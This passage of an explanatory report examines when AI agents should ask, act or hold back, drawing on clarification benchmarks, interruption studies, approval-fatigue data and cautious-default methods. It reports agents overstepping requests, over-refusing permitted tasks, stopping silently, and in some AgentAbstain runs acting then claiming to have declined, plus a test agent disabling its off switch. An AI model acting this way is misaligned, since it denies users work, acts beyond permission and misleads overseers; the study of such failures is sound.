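How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan or doing a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it, but they did not test this separately, and the two harnesses differ in other ways. The model matters too, since Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses they tried it in.

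They recommend choosing a harness with such a tool, but their results are a reason for caution. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, yet overstepped in about the same share of all runs (32.6% and 32.2%). It did exactly the right thing in only 15.5% of runs in Codex, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode. Many of the extra questions therefore seem to have come up in runs that would otherwise have gone well or ended harmlessly. The benchmark treats a question as a way of not acting, so its scores don't include anything the agent might have done better after an answer.

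*CONTRA* takes another approach, adding a separate procedure for finding questions. The procedure first looks for a wide range of possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the finished program behaves. The paper compares it with Ask-or-Assume, a 2026 method by Edwards and Schuster that relies on the model to decide whether to ask. With a limit of five questions, CONTRA had the best balance between finding necessary questions and avoiding needless ones for all four coding agents tested. It also found more of the necessary questions than the coding harnesses Claude Code and OpenHands. These results come from the method's own developers and a single benchmark.

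Developers can also change the training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained small language models to answer questions about financial tables and other texts. A typical question is about the amount of an operating loss carryforward, but the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can ask a simulated user what they meant before it answers.

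Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each question and training strengthens what worked better than average. Besides rewarding a correct final answer, it adds two rewards. One is for asking at the right time:

- If the question is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 points for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking.
- If the question is clear, the model loses 0.3 points for asking and gets nothing for not asking.

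The other reward is for asking something useful. A second copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The information gain is

log *P*(correct answer, given the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without the reply).

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the question scores about 0.42 points. "Could you provide more context?" scores almost nothing if the user only repeats the request, while "Which period are you asking about?" scores well because the reply identifies the right column of the table. This reward is close to the one Deng and colleagues used to train a model to ask on behalf of retail and airline agents.

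On the main test, a model with 7 billion parameters asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones. Without this training, and with a prompt that let it choose between asking and answering, the same model asked on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones. The trained model's answers also matched the correct ones more closely, scoring 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.481 for the prompted model.

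Li and colleagues then removed the added rewards to see what each one did:

| Rewards besides a correct answer | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Timing only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Usefulness only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The last row may also help explain why models seldom ask. That model had a user who would answer its questions, and asking would often have improved its final answer, but rewarding only correct answers hardly taught it to ask. One reason may be that it started from a version that never asked in tests, so it had few successful questions to learn from. The timing reward changed this by penalising the model for staying silent.

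A rate of 26% on clear questions is still high, because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test had the same mix, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous questions and 22 clear ones in every hundred, so roughly three-fifths of its requests would be needless. People rate such requests poorly, and a real agent may meet even fewer gaps worth asking about. The model asked less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't seen in training, requesting clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of them.

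CIGAsk also needs someone to label each training example as ambiguous or clear. This is feasible for questions about a table, but much harder for a long task where the agent finds a forgotten folder halfway through. The method has not been tried on agents that act with tools, where a wrong guess can do more damage than a wrong figure in an answer.

### Tests with an answer key

The four benchmarks with detailed results here (UnderSpecBench, AuthorizationBench, Ambig-SWE and the main test of CIGAsk) all fix a correct answer in advance. Each UnderSpecBench task has one safe action. In Ambig-SWE the missing details are in the full report, and in the CIGAsk test the simulated user knows which year they meant. These benchmarks therefore test whether an agent can discover an unstated intention, but not what it does when the user has not decided what they want.

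AuthorizationBench comes closest to including such cases. Some of its instructions contain conflicting goals that the user has not ranked. But the list of forbidden actions is still fixed, and the simulated user's prompt contains a "true intent" to restate if the agent asks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may give inconsistent instructions, change their preferences or respond to how the agent frames a request.

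One of their examples shows how hard it can be to write the answer key. A performer asks an AI agent to send their show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sends the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator thought this went beyond the request, while the AI judge treated the additions as harmless context. The performer is fictional, but a real one might not have decided how much to share until they saw the message.

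A fixed answer key also hides some mistakes. An agent that guesses correctly gets full marks, even when a real user would have wanted to make the decision herself. The wording of a question can also steer an undecided person's answer, but the test is unlikely to reveal this because a simulated user with a fixed intention is meant to give the same answer however the agent words its question.

Anthropic's usage data come from real people, some of whom had surely not decided what they wanted. Claude Code most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which undecided users often need. But the categories don't separate users who already had a preference from those who formed one when they saw the options.

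To test this properly, researchers would need real people with decisions they have not yet made. They could describe the same choice to each person twice, a few days apart and in different words, and look for cases where the answers differ. Because no single answer would be correct in those cases, the researchers could grade the agent on whether it noticed that the choice was open, gave the person the relevant facts without steering them, and avoided doing anything irreversible before the person decided.

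## What questions cost the people who are asked

The agent on the build server must estimate how much a question would burden the user before it can decide whether the question is worth asking. The earlier example put this at 10 minutes, a figure that combines several different burdens.

Suppose the agent asks about the old experiments while she is writing a report. She spends a minute or two reading the message and choosing an answer, then needs more time to find her place in the report. If she is in a meeting and doesn't see the message for two hours, the agent may do nothing in that time. She may be irritated, especially if the agent could have found the answer itself. If the agent has already asked ten questions that afternoon, she may read the next one less carefully.

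A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, a shorter message is quicker to answer but doesn't prevent a two-hour delay. The loss of attention is the easiest to overlook because it makes later questions less useful, and an agent that weighs each question separately never counts that effect.

Delay matters most when the user wants to leave the agent to work alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) points out that users who must approve every command can't start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people on its business plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). This may overstate the benefit, because the people who chose auto mode may already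 have been more productive.

### Interrupting someone at work

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 students to answer a set of emails as if they managed a company's personnel department. In one condition the students worked undisturbed. In another they also had to deal with phone calls and instant messages about the same subject as the emails, and in the third the calls and messages were about a different subject.

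Students finished the emails faster when interrupted, in about 20 minutes instead of 23, not counting the time spent on the interruptions. The quality of their work was no lower, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. It made no difference whether the interruptions concerned the same subject as the emails. Mark and colleagues concluded that people compensate for interruptions by working faster, and that this makes them more stressed.

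Other experiments found that people lose time. At Cardiff University, Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones gave people a simple seven-step computer task and interrupted them on screen. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) reports that even after a five-second interruption, people took longer than normal over the next step because they first had to work out where they were. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports that interruptions made the task take longer but didn't affect stress, the opposite of the 2008 result on both counts.

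These findings are partly compatible, since people can lose a few seconds at each restart and then hurry to catch up. But the studies disagree about whether the effect is lost time or strain, so an agent can't safely assume that each question takes a fixed number of minutes from the person asked.

In Mark's earlier observations of office workers, people took an average of 23 minutes to return to an interrupted task, and they usually did other work in between. People often mistake this figure for the time it takes to refocus after an interruption.

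Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan studied the timing of interruptions in *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems* (2006). Their 50 participants did ordinary computer tasks and were given small side tasks, either in the middle of a main task or between two. When the side tasks came in the middle, people took 3% to 27% longer on the main tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance than when they came between tasks. Their anxiety also rose twice as much. The side tasks were the same in both cases, so the differences came from the timing.

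It is hard to estimate from these numbers how much a question from an AI agent burdens the user. The interruptions in the experiments didn't help people with their own goals, while an agent's question may save the user from redoing the work. But she has to recall what the agent is doing as well as find her way back to her own task. The experiments also didn't test how carefully people answer their fiftieth question.

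The result about timing is the most likely to apply to AI agents. Right after a user assigns a task, she is still thinking about it, so a question doesn't interrupt anything else. A question that isn't urgent can also wait until she checks on the agent. That may well be soon, since Mark told Gallup, the polling company, that people are as likely to interrupt themselves as to be interrupted by others.

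### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A permission prompt can interrupt the user as much as a clarifying question, but its answer is usually obvious because the software shows one before any action of a certain kind, such as running a command, even when it's clear what the user wants. A good clarifying question is about a choice the agent can't make from the evidence it has, so the answer is much harder to predict.

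Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic warns that constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Neither figure proves that users are inattentive, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. But the figures suggest that most prompts accomplish little. At a 97% approval rate, a user answers about 33 prompts for every one she refuses. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, however, so a question about a plan is far more likely to change what the agent does.

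Anthropic also tested attention directly. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

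The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, though testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue within the session can't explain why five out of six approved the command even early on. Some may have brought the habit of approving from their normal work, and others may not have cared much about a practice environment. Anthropic also published these results to justify replacing prompts with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

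A question that the user doesn't read can be worse than no question. In the earlier example without an archive, leaving the folder alone had an expected loss of 60 minutes. If the agent asks whether to delete it and she clicks yes without reading, the expected loss is 120 minutes. A careful answer would reduce it to 12. If *r* is the probability that she reads the question properly, the expected loss is

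12*r* + 120(1 − *r*),

which is less than 60 only if *r* is above about 56%. That is before counting her time. If she has been clicking through trivial approvals all afternoon, the agent may do better to leave the folder alone.

Some users turn the prompts off, so they no longer see the few that matter. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

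Clarifying questions may cause fatigue more slowly than approval prompts do. A list of options has no single button that always means "carry on", so it is harder to answer by reflex. But a user who gets many needless questions could still start picking the first option out of habit.

### Asking needlessly and failing to ask

Users complain about agents that ask too much and about agents that don't ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology, draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. The researchers used a language model to find accounts of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user didn't expect, and sorted the resulting 6,623 failures into 23 categories. The agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking in 276 failures (4.2%) and asked needlessly in 81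 (1.2%).

People are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question, so acting without asking isn't necessarily three times as common. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and said whether they had experienced each kind of failure. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no relation to how many respondents had experienced them (the correlation was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

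The same people rated how serious each failure was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They rated needless asking 1.93 on average, one of the lowest scores. Acting without asking was among the failures they judged both more serious and harder to notice than average. This makes sense because a user sees a needless question immediately but may not learn about an unapproved action until much later.

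Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but the low score for needless asking was statistically clear. The evidence that acting without asking is unusually serious is weaker, since only two other failures, bypassing security controls and exposing private information, were clearly rated more serious than the rest.

The ratings also concern single incidents. A user might prefer one needless question to one unapproved deletion but feel differently about twenty needless questions a day, which the survey didn't cover. Nearly all the participants used agents often, so the survey also missed people who had given up on agents because of constant questions. The results are a good reason to ask before doing something serious that the user may not want, but they don't justify asking about everything.

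### Rules that users write in advance

Many participants in that survey suggested changing an agent's permissions after it had exceeded its authority. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could reduce the number of prompts by writing permission rules beforehand.

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day. It took 18 actions while handling email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

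One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. People in the third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed actions | Wrote rules first |
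|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but didn't reliably save time. After adjustment, the people who wrote rules spent 13 seconds less than those who approved everything, with a 95% confidence interval from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, because people write the rules only once.

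People who wrote rules also blocked fewer unrequested actions than either of the other groups, although only the difference from the first group remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. This was mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything.

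Part of that gap could come from cautious people choosing "never" and so not seeing the prompts they would have refused. But this can't explain all of it, because of all 245 unrequested actions in the group that wrote rules, including those the rules settled automatically, 148 (60%) went ahead, still well above 40%. Yan's experiment can't show why, but people may have felt safer because they had already set rules, and looked less carefully at each prompt.

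Also, not every approved action was clearly a failure. When the assistant asked 31 participants in this group about calling the airport to confirm the flight, all of them agreed. The tasks hadn't required the call, but people may have welcomed it. They may also have approved things they would refuse in real life, because no real money or messages were involved.

Another result suggests that some of these preferences weren't settled. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle certain actions. In 56 cases, a participant in the rule-writing group said "never" to an unrequested action, then chose "ask" for its category. Participants later approved 24 of those actions. An advance rule can save the user a question she has already decided. If she hasn't decided, "ask" may be the only rule she can honestly write, and it postpones the question.

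### Remembering earlier answers

An agent can also ask fewer questions by reusing what the user has already told it. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to "normalize" some data, which could mean rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 or expressing each one as a distance from the average. If he has always meant the second, he probably means it now. In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 language models could learn from such habits. They created simulated users who each left out the same kind of detail in every request, and gave the models either no history or five finished sessions with the same user.

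With the history, the share of tasks that models solved in their first reply rose by 15.6 percentage points on average. They also reached a solution in 0.81 fewer turns. A turn could be a question or a failed attempt, so the number of questions may not have fallen by the same amount.

Some of the gain came from seeing finished sessions, whoever the user was. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with three models, giving them other users' histories. GPT-5.5 solved 2.3% of tasks in its first reply without any history, 29.0% with other users' histories and 31.0% with the right user's, so other people's sessions helped it almost as much. For GLM-5.2 the figures were 18.7%, 34.7% and 46.7%, so more than two-fifths of its improvement depended on having the right user's history.

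Adding a step that checked the history first helped further. If earlier sessions settled the current request, this step pointed the model to the most useful session. Otherwise, it identified what the model still needed to ask. With this step, GPT-5.5 solved 44.3% of tasks in its first reply.

### When a remembered answer goes stale

The simulated users in that test never changed their habits, so an old answer stayed correct. Real users' answers go out of date. Suppose the build server's user said in March that old experiment outputs could be deleted because the project had ended. If she restarts the project in June, the reason for her answer no longer holds.

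An agent can also apply a remembered answer too widely from the start. The person who answered may have been talking about a different server, or about outputs that were quick to reproduce. And if they answered in a hurry, before making up their mind, the agent turns a momentary choice into a standing rule by storing it.

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents keep up with such changes. They simulated four months of work and private life for four users based on characters from two television comedies. The users had preferences about how an agent should treat them, including when it should act alone and how it should ask for missing information. Five times, the user changed one of these preferences after something the agent did went badly.

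Agents with the best memory system, which kept its notes in a single file, chose the right behaviour both before and after a preference changed in 25.4% of cases. Agents without memory did so in 11.2%. Three systems that searched stored messages or extracted memories did little or no better than no memory, at 10.8% to 15.0%. When the researchers told the agents the current preference, the agents chose correctly both times in 98.3% of cases. The models could act on an up-to-date preference, but the memory systems seldom supplied one.

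The notes also made agents worse at telling situations apart. When a user wanted different behaviour at work and in private life, agents with the notes got both right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory. For example, one user asked the agent in a private conversation to work on one task at a time, and the agent often did the same at work, where the user preferred something else. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only four simulated users, but agents clearly can remember a preference without remembering where it applies.

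Earlier approvals cause similar mistakes. In a test, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

An agent should therefore store each answer with the question, the user's reason, the date, and the files or situation it concerned. Suppose a user said in March that the agent could delete a project's outputs because the project had been abandoned. Before relying on that answer, the agent can check for recent work on the project. If it finds any, it should ask again and mention her earlier answer, so that she doesn't have to think the question through from scratch.

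How long an agent can rely on an answer depends on what happens if the answer is wrong. In the earlier example, deleting the folder was better than archiving it only if the chance that she wanted it was below 2.5%. If she was certain when she said "delete" but there is a 1% chance each month that she changes her mind, the chance that she wants the folder is about 2% after two months and about 3% after three. So after three months the agent should archive the folder or ask again. It could rely on her preference for short file names for years, because a badly named file is easy to rename.

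## Cautious defaults when there is no answer

Sometimes the agent has no earlier answer to rely on and can't get a new one. The build server's user may be on a plane until after the release, or she may reply that she doesn't know. The agent still has to do something about the disk, so it falls back on a cautious default.

### Four defaults for one folder

Suppose the disk holds 2,000 GB and is still 89% full after the agent clears the old caches. Removing the 200 GB folder of experiment outputs would bring the disk down to 79% full.

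The simplest default is for the agent to stop and leave the folder and the disk as they are. This destroys nothing, but the user still has the whole problem, perhaps an hour before the release.

The agent can instead act on the narrowest reading of the request, doing only what the request must allow to make sense. She asked for lower disk use, so she must accept removing something, and the least she could have meant is removing files the server can regenerate. The agent therefore keeps looking for those, such as leftovers from last month's builds. This might bring disk use down to 84%, and the agent would then stop, because this reading doesn't let it remove the experiments or increase the monthly bill.

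Another default is to replace the doubtful action with a reversible one. Moving the folder to an archive frees the same 200 GB, and the user can restore it later. Similarly, instead of permanently enlarging the server's disk, the agent might be able to rent a second disk for one night.

Finally, the agent can finish the settled part of the task and leave the rest. It clears everything it is sure about, checks that nothing else will block the release, and writes down the facts the user will need about the folder. The user then has one decision to make and doesn't have to investigate first. The agent may do much the same work as it would on the narrowest reading of the request, but it treats the folder as an open question rather than as something the request excluded.

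An agent can safely finish part of a task only if that part makes sense by itself. In an example from *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Her request to cancel is explicit, but several models cancelled first, found that they couldn't make the new booking, and left her with no flight. A cautious agent would check that the new booking is possible before cancelling the old one.

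Archiving was the best choice under the earlier estimates, so the agent should first look for a reversible substitute like it. If archiving isn't possible, the agent can finish the part of the task that is already settled.

### Treating unknown changes as forbidden

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, turned this kind of caution into an exact procedure. Their example is a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and other routes require it to move boxes or open a door. The user hasn't told it whether it may do any of this. The robot proceeds in four steps:

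1. It lists the features of its surroundings that its actions could change. It sorts them into free features, which it knows it may change, locked features, which it knows it must not change, and unknown features.
2. It treats every unknown feature as locked and looks for the best plan that changes only free ones.
3. It works out which unknown features are worth asking about. A feature matters only if the best plan would change it under some possible set of answers, so the robot never asks about a box that isn't in the way of any good route.
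4. It asks about a limited number of these features, chosen to minimise its worst-case regret, and then plans again using the answers.

Regret here means how much worse the robot does with its question than it would have done with the best alternative question. Let *V*(*q*, *c*) be the value of the best plan it may follow after asking *q*, when *c* is the set of changes the user actually allows. The maximum regret of *q* is

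max over *q*′ and *c* of [*V*(*q*′, *c*) − *V*(*q*, *c*)].

The robot asks the question for which this figure is smallest.

Suppose the build server's user is boarding her plane and has time for one question. The agent can ask to delete the folder or ask to enlarge the disk. Without permission for either, someone has to spend 60 minutes finding space. Deleting the folder, if she allows it, does her no harm. Enlarging the disk would bother her about as much as 20 minutes of work.

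| What she would allow | Loss after asking about the folder | Loss after asking about the disk | Regret of asking about the folder | Regret of asking about the disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only deleting the folder | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Only enlarging the disk | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Asking about the folder can be at most 40 minutes worse than the alternative, while asking about the disk can be 60 minutes worse, so the agent should ask about the folder.

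This method needs no probabilities, which helps when the agent has no basis for estimating them, but it doesn't use good evidence when there is some. If there is a 5% chance that she would allow the deletion and a 95% chance that she would allow the larger disk, the expected loss is 57 minutes if the agent asks about the folder and 22 minutes if it asks about the disk. Under this rule, the agent would still ask about the folder. When its estimates are this clear, an agent should use the value of information instead.

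The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, address the case where it has none. They rule out standing still, which they call "trivially safe", by requiring the robot to reach its goal. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or establishes that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the person.

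The order of the questions affects how many the agent has to ask. Suppose the agent has two ways to make room. Both require taking the server offline for ten minutes, and each needs one further change of its own. There is a 50% chance that the user would allow the interruption and a 60% chance for each of the other changes. The agent should ask about the interruption first, because a refusal rules out both plans. In an example with this structure and these probabilities, Zhang and colleagues found that the robot needs 1.7 questions on average if it starts with the shared change, and 2.24 if it starts with a change that the person is more likely to allow.

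Both papers assume that the person already regards every feature as either free or locked. A user who hasn't decided about the folder regards it as neither. The cautious half of the method still works for her, since the folder stays on the unknown list and the agent leaves it alone. The questions are less helpful, because if she can answer "I don't know", the agent may ask about every feature and still neither find a safe plan nor show that none exists.

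The agent also has to know what its actions will change. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that don't know this, such as one that pushes a box across a rug without knowing that this will dirty the rug. On the build server, a colleague's script might read a cache that looks disposable every night.

Treating unknown changes as forbidden is also difficult in practice, because almost every command on a real server changes a log file or a timestamp. An agent that treated all of these as locked could do almost nothing, so it needs a long list of free features, and nobody will write one out. Like Lieber's servant, it has to infer most of the list from custom. The default therefore reduces how much the agent has to infer, but still leaves a good deal.

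### A penalty for closing off options

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method that needs no such list. Attainable utility preservation reduces an agent's reward for any action that changes how well it could pursue other goals later. The penalty for an action *a* is

Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|,

summed over a set of extra goals. *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how much of goal *i* the agent could still achieve after taking the action, and *Q*ᵢ(nothing) is how much it could achieve after doing nothing at that step. The designer scales the penalty and multiplies it by a number λ that sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, partly so that an agent doesn't profit from avoiding being switched off.

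Deleting the experiments would make every goal that needs them much harder to reach, while archiving them would change little, so an agent with this penalty would tend to prefer archiving even without knowing what the user plans to do with the files. The extra goals don't have to resemble the user's. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough for the agent to avoid side effects, probably because most goals depend on some of the same things.

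They tested the method only in small grid worlds, where an agent can learn these values by trial and error. Doing the same for a server full of files would be much harder. The strength of the penalty, λ, is also hard to choose. With λ above 1, the agents never finished by reaching the goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent works, which allows a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

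For an agent on the build server, the idea is perhaps most useful as a check before acting. The agent can think of a few things the user might want next month and see which ones the action would rule out.

### What courts do with gaps in contracts

Courts face a similar problem when a contract doesn't cover the point in dispute. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner distinguished two kinds of default rule. A majoritarian default copies what most parties would have agreed to. For example, if two American businesses agree on a sale of goods but leave out the price, a court can supply a reasonable one.

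A penalty default is a term that the parties would not want, chosen to give at least one of them a reason to speak up. For example, if two businesses leave the quantity out of a sales contract, a court generally won't enforce it. Neither business wants that result, so both have a reason to write the quantity down.

Such a rule can also draw out information that only one side has. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late while the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier didn't have to pay for the lost profits because it could not have foreseen them. Ayres and Gertner argued that this rule gives a customer who could lose an unusually large amount a reason to tell the carrier, which can then take more care or charge more.

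An agent could keep people's results by default because most users would want that, or it could refuse to delete any file the user hasn't named. The second rule suits a user who has a list in mind but doesn't give it, because the refusal would annoy her and she would probably give the list next time. It doesn't help a user who has no view yet, since annoyance can't make her reveal a decision she hasn't made.

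The majoritarian default doesn't suit her well either. What most people would do with old experiments is weak evidence of what she will decide, and an agent that acts on it treats her as if she had agreed.

Ben-Shahar (2004) makes a related objection in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*. When the parties to a contract deliberately leave a term open, both kinds of default supply a definite one, so the parties lose the power to approve or reject it. He proposes that whoever wants to enforce such a contract should have to accept, within reason, the version of the open terms that most favours the other side.

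Suppose a landlord and a tenant agree on everything except the rent, and reasonable rents range from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. A court that copied the market might choose $4,000. Under Ben-Shahar's rule, a tenant who sues to enforce the lease has to pay $5,000, and a landlord who sues can charge only $3,000. The party that wanted to back out has little reason to object, because it gets the best terms within the reasonable range. Ben-Shahar also cites a California case in which a buyer had agreed to pay $50,000 for 16 unspecified acres of a 450-acre property. The court was willing to enforce the sale, but only for land the seller picked.

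An agent that relies on a vague request as its permission is a little like the party enforcing the deal, so it should interpret the permission in the way that is best for the user. Here, that means freeing the space without losing the outputs. Archiving the folder does this and leaves the choice to her, much as the court left the choice of land to the seller.

The analogy isn't exact, because Ben-Shahar's parties knew about the gap, while the user has forgotten that the folder exists. If anything, this difference strengthens the argument for leaving the decision to her, since she never had a chance to reserve it. The rule gives less guidance when no option is best for her in every respect, such as when the agent must either spend her money or delay her release.

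A majoritarian default works better if the agent predicts what most undecided people would want *it* to do, rather than what they would want done with the folder. Most people who haven't made up their minds would want to keep the decision for themselves if that were little trouble. This preference is much easier to predict than the decision itself, and it also supports using the archive.

### When holding back does harm

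Doing nothing can also cause harm, and some formal methods don't count that harm. Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing, so doing nothing never incurs a penalty. But on a real server, a disk that fills up overnight can stop a database from saving customers' orders, and the release might fix a security flaw that attackers are already using. In either case, waiting until the user lands could do more lasting damage than deleting the experiments.

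Often the agent can take a small step that prevents the worst outcome and leaves the rest for her, such as moving just enough files to keep the database running until morning. In most cases holding back is still the safer mistake, because a team can usually ship a release a day late, while the lost outputs would take three weeks to reproduce. But the agent should check whether waiting would do more harm tonight.

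Holding back too often also does harm that isn't visible in any single case. If the user keeps finding work unfinished, she may stop delegating or give the agent much broader permissions than she would like.

### What counts as narrow or reversible

Which reading is narrowest depends on how someone describes the options. Removing the experiments is one deletion if the agent counts folders and 40,000 if it counts files. A reading that limits deletion may also lead the agent to spend money on a larger disk, while one that limits spending may lead it to delete files. A narrow reading of a prohibition, such as "Never delete release files", lets the agent do more.

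Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that someone has given the robot a suitable list of features that the person understands. Without such a list, the agent should compare readings by what the user could lose under each, not by how modest they sound. If one reading risks her files and another risks her money, there may be no narrowest reading, and the agent should use a different default.

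Reversibility is also hard to judge. Scripts that read the experiments from their old location will fail once the agent moves them. The copy may be incomplete, or the archive may be open to people who weren't supposed to see the results. Some effects also appear late. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent could disable a switch that was about to turn it off. The penalty measured effects only one step ahead, where disabling the switch made little difference, so the version of the agent that couldn't plan further ahead failed the test.

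The agent can test some of this before it removes anything. It can compare the copy with the original, restore a few files, and leave a link at the old location. It should treat an action as irreversible if other people will see the result. The user can cancel a meeting invitation after twelve colleagues have read it, but they will still know what it said.

### Whether agents hold back when they should

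AgentAbstain, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, measures whether agents can tell when not to go ahead with a task. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair consists of a task that is fine to carry out and a copy with a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment that makes going ahead wrong. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing based on an approved 2024 document, but in the altered version the document is dated 2025 in a registry.

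An agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

The 17 models passed 45.7% of the pairs on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The models correctly handled an average of 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but only 59.1% of those they should have declined.

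The two leading models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it should have declined. Opus 4.7 correctly handled 76.5% and 79.0%, so it was more cautious but failed more of the tasks it should have carried out. Across the models, success on one task in a pair barely predicted whether a model would decline the other. This suggests that developers can't rely on general improvements in ability to make models more restrained.

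The stakes made little difference to how often agents correctly declined a task. They declined 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending money or deleting a file, and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the evidence, so missing the problem wasn't the main difficulty.

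A language model wrote the tasks, although three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and each judged at least 94% of them well designed. Companies have released stronger models since the test. We can also learn little from the test about which cautious default an agent would choose, because refusing and asking are the only correct responses to the altered tasks. An agent that found a reversible substitute would get no particular credit.

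In these results, agents held back without refusing or asking in 17.8% of runs on tasks they should have declined, much as some agents in UnderSpecBench stopped after describing a plan. They openly declined in 59.9% of runs and carried on in 19.7%. In the remaining 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have declined it.

Liu and colleagues count a silent stop as a failure, even though it does no direct harm. This seems right, because the task is left undone and nobody has been asked about it. The user might land, see no message, and assume the disk is ready. Whichever default the agent uses, it should tell her what it left undone and what she still has to decide. If she won't see the message before the release, the agent should also tell whoever is running the release, provided it has permission to contact them.

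## Acting first and reporting afterwards

Instead of holding back, the agent can act on its best reading of the request and report afterwards. On the build server, it might move the old experiments to an archive and leave the user this message:

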